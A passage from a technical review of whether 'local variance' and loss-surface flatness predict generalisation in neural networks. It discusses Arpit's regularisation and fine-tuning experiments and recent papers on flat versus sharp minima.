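He trained networks with two hidden layers on 10,000 CIFAR-10 images, varying their width and one form of regularisation at a time. As he increased dropout from zero, local variance and test loss both fell at first. With more dropout, local variance kept falling but test loss rose, because the networks could no longer fit their training data. The plot of test loss against local variance is therefore U-shaped. Label smoothing, which replaces each label with a less certain target, gave the same shape. With weight decay, all the networks fitted their training data well, and test loss fell as local variance fell across the whole range.

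An underfitted network can be insensitive to changes in its weights because it has learned little. Take the model f = w₁w₂x, with a correct answer of 1 at x = 1, and add noise of variance 0.01 to each weight. With both weights at 1, the error is 0 and the local variance is about 0.02. If strong regularisation holds both weights at 0.1, the model predicts 0.01. Its squared error is then 0.98, but its local variance is only about 0.0002. A network that gives the same output for every input could have a local variance near zero.

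Part of the U shape for label smoothing may come from how Arpit measured loss. His strongest setting gives the correct class a target probability of 0.19 and each of the other nine classes 0.09. A network that matched these targets on every test image would classify all of them correctly, but its cross-entropy on the original labels would be 1.66. Its outputs would be small, and so would its measured local variance, because the estimator scales its noise to the outputs.

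### Choosing between trained models

Arpit also used local variance to choose between five combinations of weight decay, dropout and label smoothing, training a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with each combination at four widths. At every width, one moderate combination had both the lowest local variance and the lowest test loss. The two combinations with little or no regularisation had the highest local variance and overfitted. Output size probably doesn't explain the whole result, because two other combinations used stronger label smoothing than the moderate one. But the experiment compared only five combinations. A comparison with output size alone would show how much local variance adds.

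The Oxford Pets experiment was closer to ordinary practice. Arpit fine-tuned four ImageNet-pretrained networks to recognise 37 breeds of cat and dog, after replacing 10% of the training labels with wrong ones. Within each architecture, recipes that gave lower local variance on the training images also gave higher validation accuracy. The relationship was looser between architectures, where networks with similar local variance could differ in accuracy.

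The relationship between local variance and validation accuracy also depended on the networks fitting their training labels closely. In preliminary runs with SGD instead of Adam, an optimiser that adapts the step size for each weight, the networks memorised fewer of the wrong labels, their training loss stayed higher, and local variance predicted validation accuracy poorly. Local variance is therefore less useful when labels are unreliable, since a network that does not memorise wrong labels has a higher training loss but may be the better one.

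Arpit compared seven pretrained architectures on ImageNet, and the more accurate ones typically had lower local variance. Unlike in the other measurements, he fine-tuned with AdamW, a version of Adam, at a learning rate of 10⁻⁸, so a typical weight could move by less than about 0.00001 in total. The size of Adam's steps depends little on the size of the gradients, so how far the weights moved may have depended more on the learning rate than on the added noise. Arpit considers his method much more reliable for comparing recipes within one architecture than for comparing architectures.

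### Does flatness predict generalisation?

There is a larger literature on whether flatness predicts generalisation. If the loss is half the squared error, then near a minimum with small errors, the expected rise in training loss under isotropic noise is half the local variance. Testing whether flatness predicts generalisation is therefore close to testing whether local variance predicts test error, for one particular choice of C.

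*Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (2025) sets out the usual arguments linking flat minima to good test performance. The weights of a flat minimum can be stored with less precision, so the model has a shorter description and is simpler in that sense. Flatness is also associated with a wide margin, meaning that small changes do not move nearby examples across the boundary between classes. And if gradient descent tends to find minima that occupy a large volume of weight space, it will tend to find flat ones.

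Some of the best recent evidence that flatness matters for generalisation comes from grokking, in which a network memorises its training data and learns to generalise only much later. Han, Adilova and Petzka (2025), in *Flatness is Necessary, Neural Collapse is Not*, used this delay to see which properties appear with generalisation. They measured relative flatness, which does not change when one rescales a network's layers without changing its function. Both relative flatness and neural collapse, the clustering of features by class, appeared around the time generalisation began. Preventing neural collapse did not harm generalisation, but penalising flat solutions delayed it, even on tasks where grokking does not normally occur. Because this experiment intervened on flatness, it is stronger evidence than a correlation, although the penalty may also have slowed learning in other ways.

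Theoretical work shows that flatness does not guarantee good generalisation. *Flat Minima and Generalization* (2025) constructs a problem with a smooth, convex loss in which, with probability at least one half, the training loss has both a flat minimum that generalises poorly and a sharp one that generalises as well as possible. Such examples don't show which minima training usually finds. *Does Flatness imply Generalization for Logistic Loss in Univariate Two-Layer ReLU Network?* (2025) examines both which flat solutions exist and which solutions training finds for small classifiers. For any choice of labels, it constructs arbitrarily flat solutions that are extremely overconfident. In its experiments, however, gradient descent did not converge to these solutions, especially when there were many examples. Under mild assumptions, flatness did imply generalisation in part of the input range.

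Overconfidence can make a loss flat without making the network's outputs stable. With two classes, the curvature of the cross-entropy with respect to the score difference is q(1 − q), where q is the probability of one class. This curvature falls from 0.25 at a score difference of 0 to about 0.00005 at 10, where the loss is almost flat in the weights even if J(x), and therefore the local variance of the score, has not changed. *Flatness After All?* (Shoham and Mor-Yosef, 2025) reports a compatible result for a soft rank of the Hessian, which is roughly a count of the directions with appreciable curvature. This measure reliably estimates the generalisation gap for networks that are calibrated or at least not too overconfident.

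Local variance is a less reliable guide to test performance when comparing models trained with different recipes. *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima* trained image networks with and without weight decay, augmentation and SAM, using the same ten seeds for each recipe. Among unregularised networks, flatter ones had smaller generalisation gaps. But regularised networks were often sharper than unregularised ones, even by measures that ignore layer rescaling, while being more accurate and better calibrated. Separate runs of the regularised recipes also agreed more often on individual predictions. Regularisation can therefore increase sharpness around each solution while reducing variation between solutions.

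The size of the disturbance may explain some of these conflicts. *How Far Can Sharpness and Complexity Jointly Explain Generalization?* (Cheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) combines sharpness with a measure of the model's complexity. It counts how often a network that is both flatter and simpler than another still has the larger generalisation gap. If the measures were useless, this would happen about half the time.

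For a ResNet-18 without batch normalisation, with the length of the weight vector as the complexity measure, it happened in 49.5% of pairs when they measured sharpness by the trace of the Hessian. It happened in 3.4% when they instead added noise with a standard deviation of half each weight's size and measured the actual rise in loss. With the size of the network's outputs as the complexity measure, even the Hessian trace did well, at 4.1%. Arpit's estimator scales its noise to the outputs, so output size may explain some of the estimator's success too.

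These results suggest that the trace formula may predict generalisation poorly even where it describes small disturbances accurately, since it applies only when the noise is small. Flatness under large noise does not reliably predict generalisation either. For a WideResNet without batch normalisation, the network that was both flatter under large noise and smaller in output size still had the larger generalisation gap in 31% of pairs.
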